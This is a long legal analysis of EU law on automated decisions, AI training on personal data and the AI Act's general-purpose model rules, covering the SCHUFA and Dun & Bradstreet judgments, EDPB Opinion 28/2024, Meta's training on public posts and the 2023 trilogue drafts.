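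Parliament had wanted to restrict decisions based "predominantly" on automated processing. The "draws strongly" test restores a little of that idea, but only where one company calculates a score and another acts on it. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The woman had complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, more than five years before the judgment.

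### What does the company have to explain?

The Court addressed the dispute about explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused to give or extend a contract costing €10 a month to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the assessment, told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it did disclose suggested that her credit standing was very good.

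The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The company appealed and lost in October 2019. That decision became final, but CK still did not get an explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already done enough, although it had provided nothing new. She went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought she needed at least:

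- the personal data that the company had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores, calculated by the same rule, for the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the answer. The list would have involved other people's data and possibly trade secrets. In February 2022 the court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful" required.

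The judges answered that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach a specific result. They began by comparing the language versions of the GDPR. The word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in French and Dutch and importance in Spanish and Polish, while in German and English it can also refer to how easy the information is to understand. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. Selbst and Powles had used the same kind of comparison in 2017 to argue for a flexible, practical test.

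The Court relied mainly on the provision's purpose, reasoning that people cannot effectively express their view or contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Following the *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024), the advice of an independent member of the Court, it recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The right therefore covers individual decisions, as Selbst and Powles had argued. The judges cited recital 71 in support but based the duty on Article 15, which fits Wachter and colleagues' view of the recital. The judgment does not discuss Parliament's failed attempt to put an explanation in the article on automated decisions.

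The Court of Justice gave four indications of what a company must provide:

- The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used in the decision.
- A complex formula is not enough by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result.
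- The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it.

If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the one that it had shown to CK, it also had to explain the difference.

Trade secrets can limit what the person sees, but the company cannot decide this alone. It must give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much to disclose. The same applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores that the Vienna expert wanted. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a provision, because a member state cannot fix the result of a case-by-case assessment in advance.

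### A refused phone contract

Suppose a customer applies online for a €10-a-month phone contract. The phone company gets her score from a credit agency, and its software rejects her because she scored 480 and the minimum is 500. (The numbers are invented.) The relevant text of the GDPR was the same at all three dates in the table, but her ability to insist on an explanation changed.

| Date | What she could demand from the phone company | What she could demand from the credit agency |
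|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Human intervention and a chance to contest the refusal, if the company relied on a contract or consent; information about the logic, though it might know only the score and the cut-off | Her data and the correction of errors; if she asked about the logic, the agency could reply that it had made no decision and that its method was secret |
| After SCHUFA, December 2023 | The same | Also meaningful information about the logic behind the score, provided that the phone company draws strongly on it; it was still unclear what this had to include |
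| After Dun & Bradstreet, February 2025 | The same, with an intelligible explanation of any automated decision of its own | An intelligible explanation of which data the agency used and how they led to her score; an authority or court decides on any claim of secrecy |

In 2025 the agency might give a good answer by telling her that it had considered her payment history, her age and her time at her address. It would add that two late payments had lowered her score by 60 points, and that without them she would have scored 540 and got the contract. She could then check whether she really had paid late. The agency would not comply if it sent her only the formula. However, even a perfect explanation would not entitle her to the contract, and a human reviewer could refuse her again because of the same two payments.

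The Court's ruling came eight years and ten months after the EU adopted the GDPR on 27 April 2016, and six years and nine months after the regulation began to apply in May 2018. Part of the delay arose because the Court suspended CK's case in December 2022 to wait for the SCHUFA judgment and resumed it in February 2024. The ruling settled only what the law meant, so the Vienna court still had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must tell CK.

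### What is still unclear for complex models

The judgment works well for a score with a handful of factors but is harder to apply to deep learning, in which a model passes data through many layers and adjusts a very large number of internal values during training. In *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, Loredan writes that the Court arguably confirmed a right to an explanation, but that reverse-engineering a specific deep-learning decision is impractical. The patterns that such a model learns may not correspond to anything with a human name, so a company may be unable to state the "principles actually applied", even if it is willing to.

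The company can still test how the output changes when it changes the input, which is the kind of information the Court suggested. But when a model has hundreds of inputs, many different explanations may be true. The same applicant might have succeeded with one fewer late payment, €200 more income a month or a different postcode. The judges did not specify which of these the company has to mention, and a company worried about a discrimination claim would rather leave out the postcode. They also did not specify how closely a simplified explanation must match the model. Language models make this problem worse, because the fluent reasons they can produce for a recommendation may have little to do with how they arrived at it.

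It is also unclear what happens if nobody can produce an adequate explanation. Selbst and Powles accepted in 2017 that companies could not lawfully use a technology that could not provide what the law required. The Court's statement that complexity is no excuse suggests the same, but the judges did not have to decide whether a company must stop using a model it cannot explain. That is probably the most important open question for a bank choosing between an accurate neural network and a slightly less accurate model with 12 readable factors.

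The company that owes the explanation may also lack the information to give it. In the SCHUFA case, the agency had calculated the woman's score itself, so the Court could treat it as the decision-maker. If a developer instead sells a model to a bank and never handles the applicants' data, the bank would probably owe the explanation, and would need a contract that obliges the developer to help.

Finally, companies can try to avoid Article 22 by involving an employee in the decision. The authorities sensibly hold that token involvement does not count, but this leaves many cases unclear. For example, a recruiter may have the power to overrule a model's ranking of 300 applicants but read only the top 20 applications. Neither judgment settles whether the other 280 applicants received a decision based solely on automated processing. The legislature could clarify this, and the Commission has proposed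 changes to Article 22, but EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a Council draft appeared to drop them.

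## Whether the GDPR allows training on personal data

The GDPR has no specific rule on training AI models, so developers must work out what its general rules on personal data require. People who wanted explanations of automated decisions had to wait for the Court of Justice to rule, but the national data protection authorities gave the first EU-wide answer on training, in December 2024.

They had to interpret two open-ended terms. One is "personal data", because it is unclear whether a trained model contains any. If it does, the GDPR covers storing and running the model as well as collecting the training data. The other is "legitimate interests", the legal basis that private developers often use to train on people's data without their consent.

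### Wording from 1995

The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Recital 26 adds that identifiability depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else. The 1995 data protection directive had almost the same phrase, "all the means likely reasonably to be used", also in its Recital 26.

The notion of legitimate interests is just as old. Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR lets a company process personal data if this is necessary for its own or someone else's legitimate interests, unless the interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned override them. Article 7(f) of the directive set essentially the same test. The vagueness of both notions therefore predates the 2015 trilogue.

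The negotiators did influence the details. Parliament's position of March 2014 would have let companies rely only on interests that met people's reasonable expectations. The final article has no such condition. As with the right to an explanation, Parliament's rule became a recital. Recital 47 treats expectations as one factor to consider, and this change later mattered for Meta.

Existing interpretations of the law's old wording concerned databases rather than AI models. Until 2026, the authorities' main guidance on anonymous data was an opinion from 2014. Lewis Silkin's *Schrödinger's data* (2026) points out that this opinion predates both the GDPR and the rapid growth of AI.

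### Does the model contain personal data?

On 4 September 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for an opinion, noting that the national authorities had no common position. The DPC is the lead regulator for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. The EDPB had at most 14 weeks once the file was complete, and the EDPB (2025) later acknowledged in a webinar that it is hard to consult the public in that time. It adopted its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) on 17 December.

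A language model contains internal values called parameters, not records of people's names and addresses. But researchers have extracted training data from some models, and the EDPB concluded that personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters, so models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model is never anonymous, in the EDPB's view, if it was built to provide data about people in its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice.

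Any other model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data: that someone could extract her data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain them by querying it, even by accident. The EDPB's word for the permitted likelihood is "insignificant", and it gives no figure. To apply the test, an authority should:

1. Check the three criteria from 2014, which ask whether someone could single out a person, link records about her or infer information about her. The EDPB expects that most models will need a fuller assessment of the risk.
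2. Consider the means that someone could reasonably use, given the training data, the cost and time involved, other available information and current technology.
3. Consider who might try, including people who were never meant to have access.

The developer has to supply the evidence. It can show that it filtered its sources, used techniques such as differential privacy (adding statistical noise so that no single record has much influence), and attacked its own model. One attack, membership inference, tests whether a particular person's data were in the training set. The EDPB warns that passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. An authority that finds the documentation unconvincing can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

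The result can depend on who has access to the model. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than one that anyone can download and attack with any method. A developer also cannot take back an openly released model when someone invents a better attack.

The EDPB's test requires evidence that no output relates to the people whose data the developer used. A model that has learned a politician's date of birth from news articles will probably give it to anyone who asks. On a literal reading, hardly any general chatbot trained on the web could pass this test, so developers need a legal basis for running these models as well as for training them.

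The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) may relax this for some companies. Following the Court of Justice's judgment in *EDPS v SRB*, the EDPB now explains that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. A model could then be personal data for its developer, which still has the training set, and anonymous for a customer with no realistic way to identify anyone. But a customer that processes data on the developer's behalf has to assess whether the data is personal from the developer's perspective.

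### When do legitimate interests justify training?

The Opinion divides this question into three steps, and a developer has to pass all of them.

The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify, so commercial developers will rarely fail this step.

Training must be necessary for the legitimate interest, which means that it must serve that interest and that no less intrusive method would be as effective. If a model trained without personal data would work as well, the developer may not use personal data. The amount of data must also be proportionate, which is hard to judge for a large language model because a developer can usually argue that more text will improve it.

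The authority weighs the developer's interest against the effects on people. It considers how sensitive the data are, how many people the training affects and whether they could reasonably expect their data to be used this way. That expectation depends partly on whether the data were public, where the developer got them and whether the person has any relationship with the developer. A sentence in a privacy policy is not enough to create it.

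If the balance goes against the developer, it can add safeguards. The EDPB suggests replacing names with invented ones, waiting between collecting the data and using them, and letting people opt out without giving a reason, whereas the ordinary right to object requires grounds relating to the person's own situation. Safeguards count only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires, and the EDPB's view of what it requires can change. In 2024 the EDPB listed respect for robots.txt, a file that websites use to turn away crawlers, as a possible extra safeguard. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft from July 2026, lists it among the steps that a developer "should" take to meet the basic duty to minimise data. Respecting robots.txt may therefore not count in a developer's favour in the balance.

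The Opinion lists sensible questions but does not set how much each answer counts, so two careful authorities could apply all three steps to the same model and disagree.

### What if the training was unlawful?

An authority that finds a model was trained unlawfully can fine the developer or order it to delete some of the data. If that is not possible, the authority can order it to delete the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. The EDPB says an authority may also take retraining into account as a remedy. How the unlawful training affects later use of the model depends on whether the model still contains personal data.

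| Personal data in the model? | Who uses the model? | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The developer | The authority decides case by case; if the developer relies on legitimate interests again, the earlier breach is part of the balance |
| Yes | Another company | It should have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach |
| No | Either | The GDPR does not apply to running the model itself, so the earlier breach should not affect it |

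The last row gives developers a strong reason to make their models anonymous, but it also means that a company could break the law in training and keep the benefit. The EDPB limits this risk by requiring developers to prove that their models are anonymous. Authorities can also still act against the original training, including by erasing the model, so a developer could lose even an anonymous model.

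### Whom does the Opinion bind?

The EDPB addressed the Opinion to the national authorities, and at least for them it is stronger than ordinary advice. They should take "utmost account" of it when they investigate a model. If an authority does not follow it, the matter can go back to the EDPB, which can then adopt a binding decision.

The European Data Protection Board's opinion on AI models creates no new duties for companies. It does not bind courts, so a judge can rule against a developer that followed it or accept training that a data protection authority would have stopped. The authorities also keep a lot of freedom, because the Board leaves most conclusions to case-by-case assessment.

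### Meta's training on public posts

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, prompted much of this. According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults in Europe. The DPC raised concerns, Meta paused the plan in June, and the DPC requested the Opinion in September. Meta then revised the plan and set a new start date of 27 May 2025.

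The DPC listed the improvements in its statement of 21 May. Meta had notified all users, given them more time to object and a simpler form for doing so, and updated its filters and its measures for removing identifying details. Users could also keep their posts out of the training by making them private. The DPC required a report, expected that October, on how well the safeguards worked. The DPC never declared the training lawful. In *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, Barczentewicz read the statement as implying that the DPC did not object, and noted that Hamburg's authority had then sent a hearing letter.

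A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, had meanwhile asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start. Its reasoning follows the same three steps:

- Meta's interest was economic. Taylor Wessing (2025) describes it as developing and marketing a new AI product.
- The judges saw no equally effective but less intrusive means. As heise online's *Urgent decision* reports, they had no doubt that the training needed large amounts of data, which Meta could not reliably anonymise in full.
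- On the balance, the posts were already public, Meta had removed some identifying details, and users could opt out. BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* explains that the judges accepted that the training could significantly affect users' rights, but still found that Meta's interest prevailed.

Freshfields (2025), a law firm, found the ruling convincing and consistent with the Opinion. The ruling is weakest on older posts. The judges held that users could expect AI training from 10 June 2024, when Meta announced it, but according to BDK Advokati, the judges could not establish that users could expect it for earlier posts. Meta still won, because users' expectations are only one factor in the balancing test. Under Parliament's 2014 wording, the same finding would probably have excluded the older posts, which for many users are most of what they have published.

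The ruling also has limited reach. It came in urgent proceedings, and the parties can still bring a full case. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* notes that the ruling does not bind other courts.

### A post about someone else

Suppose Lena wrote a public Facebook post in 2016 about the depression of her friend Tomas, who has no account. Meta notified Lena, who can object or make the post private, but not Tomas, who may not know about the post.

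Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as health data, unless an exception applies, for example because the person has "manifestly" made them public. The Court of Justice has held that if a company collects a mixed set of data all at once and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. The EDPB cited this ruling in its Opinion but did not analyse it, although almost any large collection of social media posts will contain sensitive items.

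The Cologne judges thought that users who post publicly about their own health have made that information public, but Tomas has not done this. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the judges assumed, without being entirely sure, that for people like him the ban takes effect only when they ask for the data to be removed. This is practical for Meta but of little help to someone who does not know that the post exists.

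If another company scraped Lena's post, the EDPB's draft on web scraping would apply. The EDPB suggests that developers who collect sensitive data incidentally may be able to rely on an earlier judgment about search engines, provided that they take measures to avoid collecting such data and to stop it from spreading. A scraper would therefore have to try to filter out Tomas's diagnosis before he complained. The draft does not cover a company's use of its own users' data, so it leaves his position against Meta unclear.

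### The position in late 2026

A developer can now make a reasonable case for training on public posts if it documents the three steps in advance, filters the data, informs people and lets them object. But no general rule guarantees that the case will succeed, and much of the detail comes from talks between companies and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes these talks as voluntary, separate from formal inquiries and aimed at influencing a product before its launch. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that the talks covered about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025.

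LinkedIn went through the same process in 2025. In March it told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it wanted to start training on members' data in November. The *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) records that the DPC identified risks and recommended changes. X instead faced a formal inquiry into the use of European users' data to train generative AI, which the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists among that year's new inquiries.

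The EDPB adopted the final version of its general guidance on legitimate interests, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on 10 November 2026, more than two years after the draft. The guidelines confirm that legitimate interests are neither a last resort nor a default choice. They have sections on direct marketing, fraud prevention and information security, but none on AI training.

The scraping draft, on which the EDPB took comments until 30 October, is more specific. Under it, a developer that collects forum posts going back 20 years, with no direct identifiers, may publish a general notice instead of contacting everyone. One that collects recent messages, names and email addresses from a closed group of 5,000 people should inform each of them. Most training sets fall between these examples. The legislature may also change the test itself. In October the Council approved a GDPR amendment that, according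 to noyb's *AI* (2026), would generally treat AI training as a legitimate interest.

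## How the rules on general-purpose models were negotiated

Most of the disputed terms in the GDPR were already old when its trilogue began, but the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models were written late in the negotiations. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no such rules. The Council and Parliament then drafted two very different versions, and the negotiators replaced both in the last weeks of 2023. Several drafts from those weeks are now public, including a leaked compromise text of 6 December 2023, so anyone can check which words changed at the end.

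### What the Council and Parliament wanted

The Commission's proposal regulated AI mainly according to its use. Software that screens job applicants, for example, was high-risk because of what employers would do with it. This approach works badly for a model that can screen applicants, translate contracts and write poems, because its developer does not know which of these a customer will use it for.

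EU governments began discussing rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports that national officials met on 17 May 2022 to discuss a French draft. The draft defined general-purpose AI systems by the tasks they perform, such as image and speech recognition.

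The Council's position of 6 December 2022 also concerned general-purpose systems. *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) explains that the high-risk requirements would not have applied to these systems directly. An implementing act would have specified how to apply the requirements, based on a detailed impact assessment. The governments had therefore agreed to impose duties without settling what they were. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected that such a central question should be settled in the legislative process because of the possible consequences for companies.

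The European Parliament (2023) adopted its amendments to the AI Act on 14 June 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. A new Article 28b covered "foundation models", which Parliament defined as models "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to many tasks (Inside Privacy, *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*). Their providers would have had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks, for example to health and fundamental rights. Providers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. Article 28b did not bind companies that only used a foundation model, though other parts of the Act might (Sidley, *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI*, 2023).

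If a developer released a language model and a small company built it into recruitment software, Parliament's text would have given the developer duties for the model itself, whatever anyone built with it. The text set out those duties, although many were broad. Under the Council's text, the developer's duties would have depended on whether it supplied a system that could be used for high-risk purposes, and the Council left most of them to an implementing act that did not exist yet.

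### Why the talks nearly failed

By the autumn, the negotiators were discussing a tiered approach, with light duties for most models and stricter ones for the most capable. Bareis's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) attributes the idea to Parliament and Spain, which held the Council presidency, while Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023) credits the Commission. According to Bareis, the stricter duties would have included adversarial testing before release and external audits afterwards.

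France opposed any regulation of foundation models, with support from Germany and Italy. On 10 November the news site Euractiv reported that the whole law was at risk. The three governments then proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, in a non-paper, an informal document that governments use to suggest ideas.

The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* describes how this would have worked. Companies could choose whether to sign a code, but it would bind them once they signed. Developers would publish model cards, short documents that describe what a model can do and where it fails. A governance body would write guidelines for the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) adds that sanctions would come only after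 systematic breaches of the codes and an analysis of what had gone wrong.

This was very far from Article 28b, and an anonymous parliamentary official told Euractiv that it was "a declaration of war". But Parliament could not ignore it, because a law needs the support of governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a law takes at least four governments, and Germany, France and Italy have almost half the population between them, so they needed only one ally. The European election in June 2024 left little time to wait for them to change their minds.

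The three governments gave two main reasons. They argued that rules for all foundation models conflicted with the Act's principle of regulating AI according to the risk of each use. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said, "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology". They also worried that an earlier idea, binding only the major providers (most of them American), might make customers trust smaller European providers less. The second reason is an argument for applying the same rules to everyone, but not for making those rules voluntary.

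Bareis, in an article published the day before the final trilogue, blames pressure from two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. This is plausible, since both had an obvious interest in lighter rules. But Bareis does not show what the companies asked for, or that either government changed its position as a result. Bareis argues more persuasively that the proposal would have shifted the costs of compliance from the largest developers to the thousands of businesses and public bodies that adapt their models.

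### Where the codes of practice came from

Neither the Council's mandate nor Parliament's provided for codes of practice for general-purpose models. Parliament's came closest, with a regular dialogue between a new AI Office and developers about compliance and good practice. On 28 November, about ten days after the non-paper became public, the presidency of the Council of the European Union sent the governments' ambassadors a new compromise that introduced codes of practice. The presidency told them that the compromise contained "only very limited obligations".

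It is reasonable to infer that the codes were a concession to the three governments. The timing fits, and the compromise has a footnote about adding a recital on model cards, which the non-paper had also proposed. But neither document proves the connection, and the presidency had good reason to make the duties sound light to ambassadors whose votes it needed.

The three governments' non-paper had proposed a code in place of legal duties. The compromise kept the idea of a code but put duties in the articles, and following a code became one way for a provider to show that it had met them. Gibson Dunn describes the deal as a middle course between the three governments' opposition to any rules and Parliament's wish for the same duties on all foundation models.

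These rules fit the bargaining explanation of vague wording better than the GDPR's do. The two sides disagreed about what developers should have to do, and the compromise combined broad duties with a new procedure for settling the details later. But the duties Parliament proposed were not precise either, and nobody in 2023 knew how best to test a model for dangerous capabilities, so the negotiators might have written similar rules even if France had not objected.

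### What changed between 28 November and 6 December

The presidency's note contains the draft the ambassadors saw. The leaked text, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, is a later version. It shows changes from "Commission compromise proposal v2", so the Commission evidently drafted an earlier compromise on rules it would later enforce.

Some of the changes made the rules stricter. Under the November draft, a model was presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The December text lowered this threshold to 10²⁵ and added duties to carry out adversarial testing and report energy consumption. Other changes made the rules lighter. The November draft required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but the December text required this only for models with systemic risk. Providers of those models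 also no longer had to engage with the Commission on drawing up codes of practice. Instead, the AI Office could invite them to take part.

Parliament won more control over future changes to the thresholds. The November draft let the Commission update them through implementing acts. The presidency had told the ambassadors that it would insist on implementing acts but might have to give way in some cases. The December text instead provides for delegated acts, which Parliament can block.

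The December text also contains mistakes typical of hurried drafting. The second test for classifying a model refers to "points a) and b)", although it is itself point b). An exemption for open models refers to a point (e) in a list that ends at (d). Neither error appears in the adopted Act. The phrases "reflecting the state of the art", "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" and "sufficiently detailed summary", which are among the vaguest, were already in the November draft and reached the law unchanged. The lawyers who checked the text could correct a wrong cross-reference, but their job did not include deciding how much detail is sufficient.

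### The leaked text and the adopted Act

The European Commission's *Article 3* (definitions) and *Article 53* (duties for all general-purpose models) and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* (extra duties for models with systemic risk) contain the adopted wording of the main provisions. The leaked text was still a proposal, with some passages in brackets. The negotiators may have made the later changes at the final trilogue or in the technical meetings of January 2024, and some may come from the final legal check. The two texts do not show who asked for a change or why.

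| Subject | Leaked text, 6 December 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of systemic risk | Significant market impact due to reach, **and** negative effects on health, safety, rights or society | Significant market impact due to reach **or** due to such negative effects | Widened the definition, but blurred the role of the market |
| Providers that do not follow an approved code | Those with systemic-risk models must show other adequate means of compliance, for the Commission's **approval** | All providers must show other adequate means, for the Commission's **assessment** | Blurred |
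| Energy consumption | A separate duty to report it for systemic-risk models, and an entry in every model's technical documentation | Only the entry in the documentation | Moved to an annex |
| Summary of training content | "Sufficiently detailed", following an AI Office template | The same | None; the question had already moved to the template |
| Recital on the summary | Comprehensive rather than technically detailed | "Generally" comprehensive; adds copyright holders' rights and trade secrets | Clarified the purpose, blurred the amount of detail |
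| Recital on a billion parameters | Such models "can" display significant generality | They "should be considered to" display it | Clarified, but only in a recital |
| Adversarial testing | A separate duty | Part of model evaluation | Clarified that the two belong together |
| Research and prototypes | No exception in the definition of a general-purpose model | Exception for models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market | Clarified, but more now depends on the date of release |
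| Copyright policy | To "respect" the law, using state-of-the-art technologies "where applicable" | To "comply with" the law; "where applicable" is gone | Clarified |
| Open-source models | Two versions of an exemption, one meant to replace the other | One exemption, from the documentation duties only, and not for systemic-risk models | Clarified |

### From "and" to "or"

The definition of systemic risk matters because providers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate such risks. A provider can also try to avoid those duties by arguing that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risks.

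The leaked text required a risk both to have a significant impact on the market because of its reach and to have negative effects. If only 40 research institutes used a model, its provider could have argued that the model had no such reach, even if it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Under the adopted definition, that argument is no longer enough, because negative effects on public health can take the place of reach. This is a considerable improvement for anyone worried about rare but catastrophic harm.

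The new sentence is also less clear about harm to public health or fundamental rights. The leaked text made such harm a separate condition. In the adopted text, it is grammatically one of two possible causes of "a significant impact on the Union market". A provider could now argue, with a basis the leaked wording did not give, that harm to people counts only if it also affects the market. A pandemic would affect the market, but systematic discrimination against a small minority might not. A court would probably reject that reading because it fits badly with the purpose of the Act.

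Even after the change, wide use alone does not create a systemic risk. The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, so some harm must be possible even when the market impact comes from reach. Both versions also require that something "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", but it is unclear whether that something is the risk or its negative effects. The provider with 40 customers might use this wording to revive its argument about reach.

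The examples of systemic risk are in a recital. The leaked version lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", and the spread of illegal, false, discriminatory "or otherwise harmful content". The adopted text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110*, omits "or otherwise harmful content". The deletion helps providers a little, since "otherwise harmful" could cover almost anything. But the list is expressly not exhaustive, so other harmful content is not excluded.

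### How much detail is sufficient?

Parliament's original version of the training summary covered only copyrighted material. The compromise extended it to all the content used for training, and the article did not change after that. The leaked text attributes the explanatory recital to Parliament, which had first wanted the summary and so also proposed limits on how technical it should be. The recital recommends that developers list the main data collections and describe other sources in narrative form, and that the AI Office provide a "simple, effective" template.

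Whether a summary is sufficient depends on its purpose. The leaked recital mentions only transparency in general, which does not indicate how much detail is required. Recital 107 of the adopted Act adds that the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights. This suggests judging a summary by whether it gives them that help. It does not help a photographer much if she cannot tell from it whether a developer probably used the archive that holds her pictures. The Court of Justice similarly used the purpose of the GDPR's right of access to decide what "meaningful information" meant.

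But under the same recital, providers should take account of trade secrets, and "comprehensive" is weakened to "generally comprehensive". A developer that regards its choice of data as a competitive advantage can rely on those words to list less of it. The negotiators made the purpose clearer but left the AI Office to decide how far secrecy should limit disclosure.

### A billion parameters

The definition of a general-purpose model requires "significant generality", a phrase that was missing from the November draft but appeared in the leaked text, along with a recital about size. According to the recital, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, "can" display such generality. (In self-supervised training, a model learns from data without human labels, for example by predicting the next word.) This is true but almost useless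 to a developer, because it does not rule any model in or out.

The adopted Recital 98 is much firmer. Such models "should be considered to" display significant generality, which is close to a presumption. However, a recital cannot override the article. A billion-parameter model trained in this way that could only forecast the weather would fit the recital, but it should fall outside the definition because it could not perform a wide range of tasks. The recital also does not settle whether the definition covers a capable model with 900 million parameters.

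The leaked recital would have supported giving the Commission the power to update the technical elements of the definition. The final Act omits that passage and gives the Commission no such power for this definition. The Commission therefore has to use guidelines, in which it has chosen computing power rather than the number of parameters as its main measure.

### Energy consumption

Parliament's mandate had included a duty on the environmental impact of foundation models, but the duty depended on a future standard. In November the presidency only asked governments whether they could accept energy measurements in the codes of practice. The leaked text made energy reporting a legal duty for models with systemic risk. It allowed estimates based on the computing resources used if the actual energy use was unknown.

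The adopted Act weakened the duty. A provider must record its model's known or estimated energy consumption in its technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request, but it does not have to report the figure on its own initiative. The Act also left open the hardest technical question, how to measure consumption, which Article 53 lets the Commission settle by delegated act. Without a common method, two developers could use the same amount of electricity and record different figures, for instance because one counted failed training runs and the other did not.

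### From "approval" to "assessment"

The word "approval" was added late. In the November draft, a provider that did not follow an approved code had to show the Commission that it complied by other adequate means, which could include other forms of self-regulation. The leaked text removed the reference to self-regulation and required the Commission's approval.

An approval is a decision that a provider could have relied on if the AI Office later took a stricter view. A provider that did not receive one would have known that it had to do more. An "assessment" only requires the Commission to examine what the provider has done, and neither Article 53 nor Article 55 sets a deadline for it or specifies what happens at the end. Developers may have welcomed the change because the adopted text is harder to read as requiring permission, but they also lost the prospect of a clear answer.

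Another small problem is that the final version requires other means of compliance from providers that do not adhere to an approved code "or" do not comply with a harmonised standard. Read literally, this exempts only providers that do both. The negotiators presumably meant providers that do neither, since the same paragraph lets providers rely on a code only until a standard is published.

The meaning of "approved" has since become unclear too. The original Act let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed that power, but Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code. Under Recital 41 of the Omnibus, providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, so a court would probably treat an adequate code as an approved one. But the recital cites Article 54(2),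 which concerns the representatives of providers based outside the EU, where the legislators evidently meant Article 55(2).

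## Which models and developers are covered, and from when

The rules that came out of the 2023 negotiations apply to a provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. So a company has to know whether its model is general-purpose, whether the company itself counts as the provider, and whether the model is on the market yet. The AI Act's definitions make this clear in obvious cases but leave many others open.

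Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, 15 days before the duties began. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It promised to review them when necessary, and in May 2026 its website still listed only the original version.

### What counts as a general-purpose model?

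Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other products. The Act does not define significant generality or indicate how many tasks make a wide range. The Commission decided that it could not list the tasks either, so it chose something that a company can measure. A model should normally count as general-purpose if:

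- its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and
- it can generate language (text, code or speech), or turn text into images or video.

The Commission admits that computing power is an imperfect sign of generality. But developers can estimate it fairly easily, and it combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number. Training a model with a billion parameters, the number given in Recital 98, on a large amount of data takes roughly 10²³ operations. The Commission included language output because it believes no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of capabilities.

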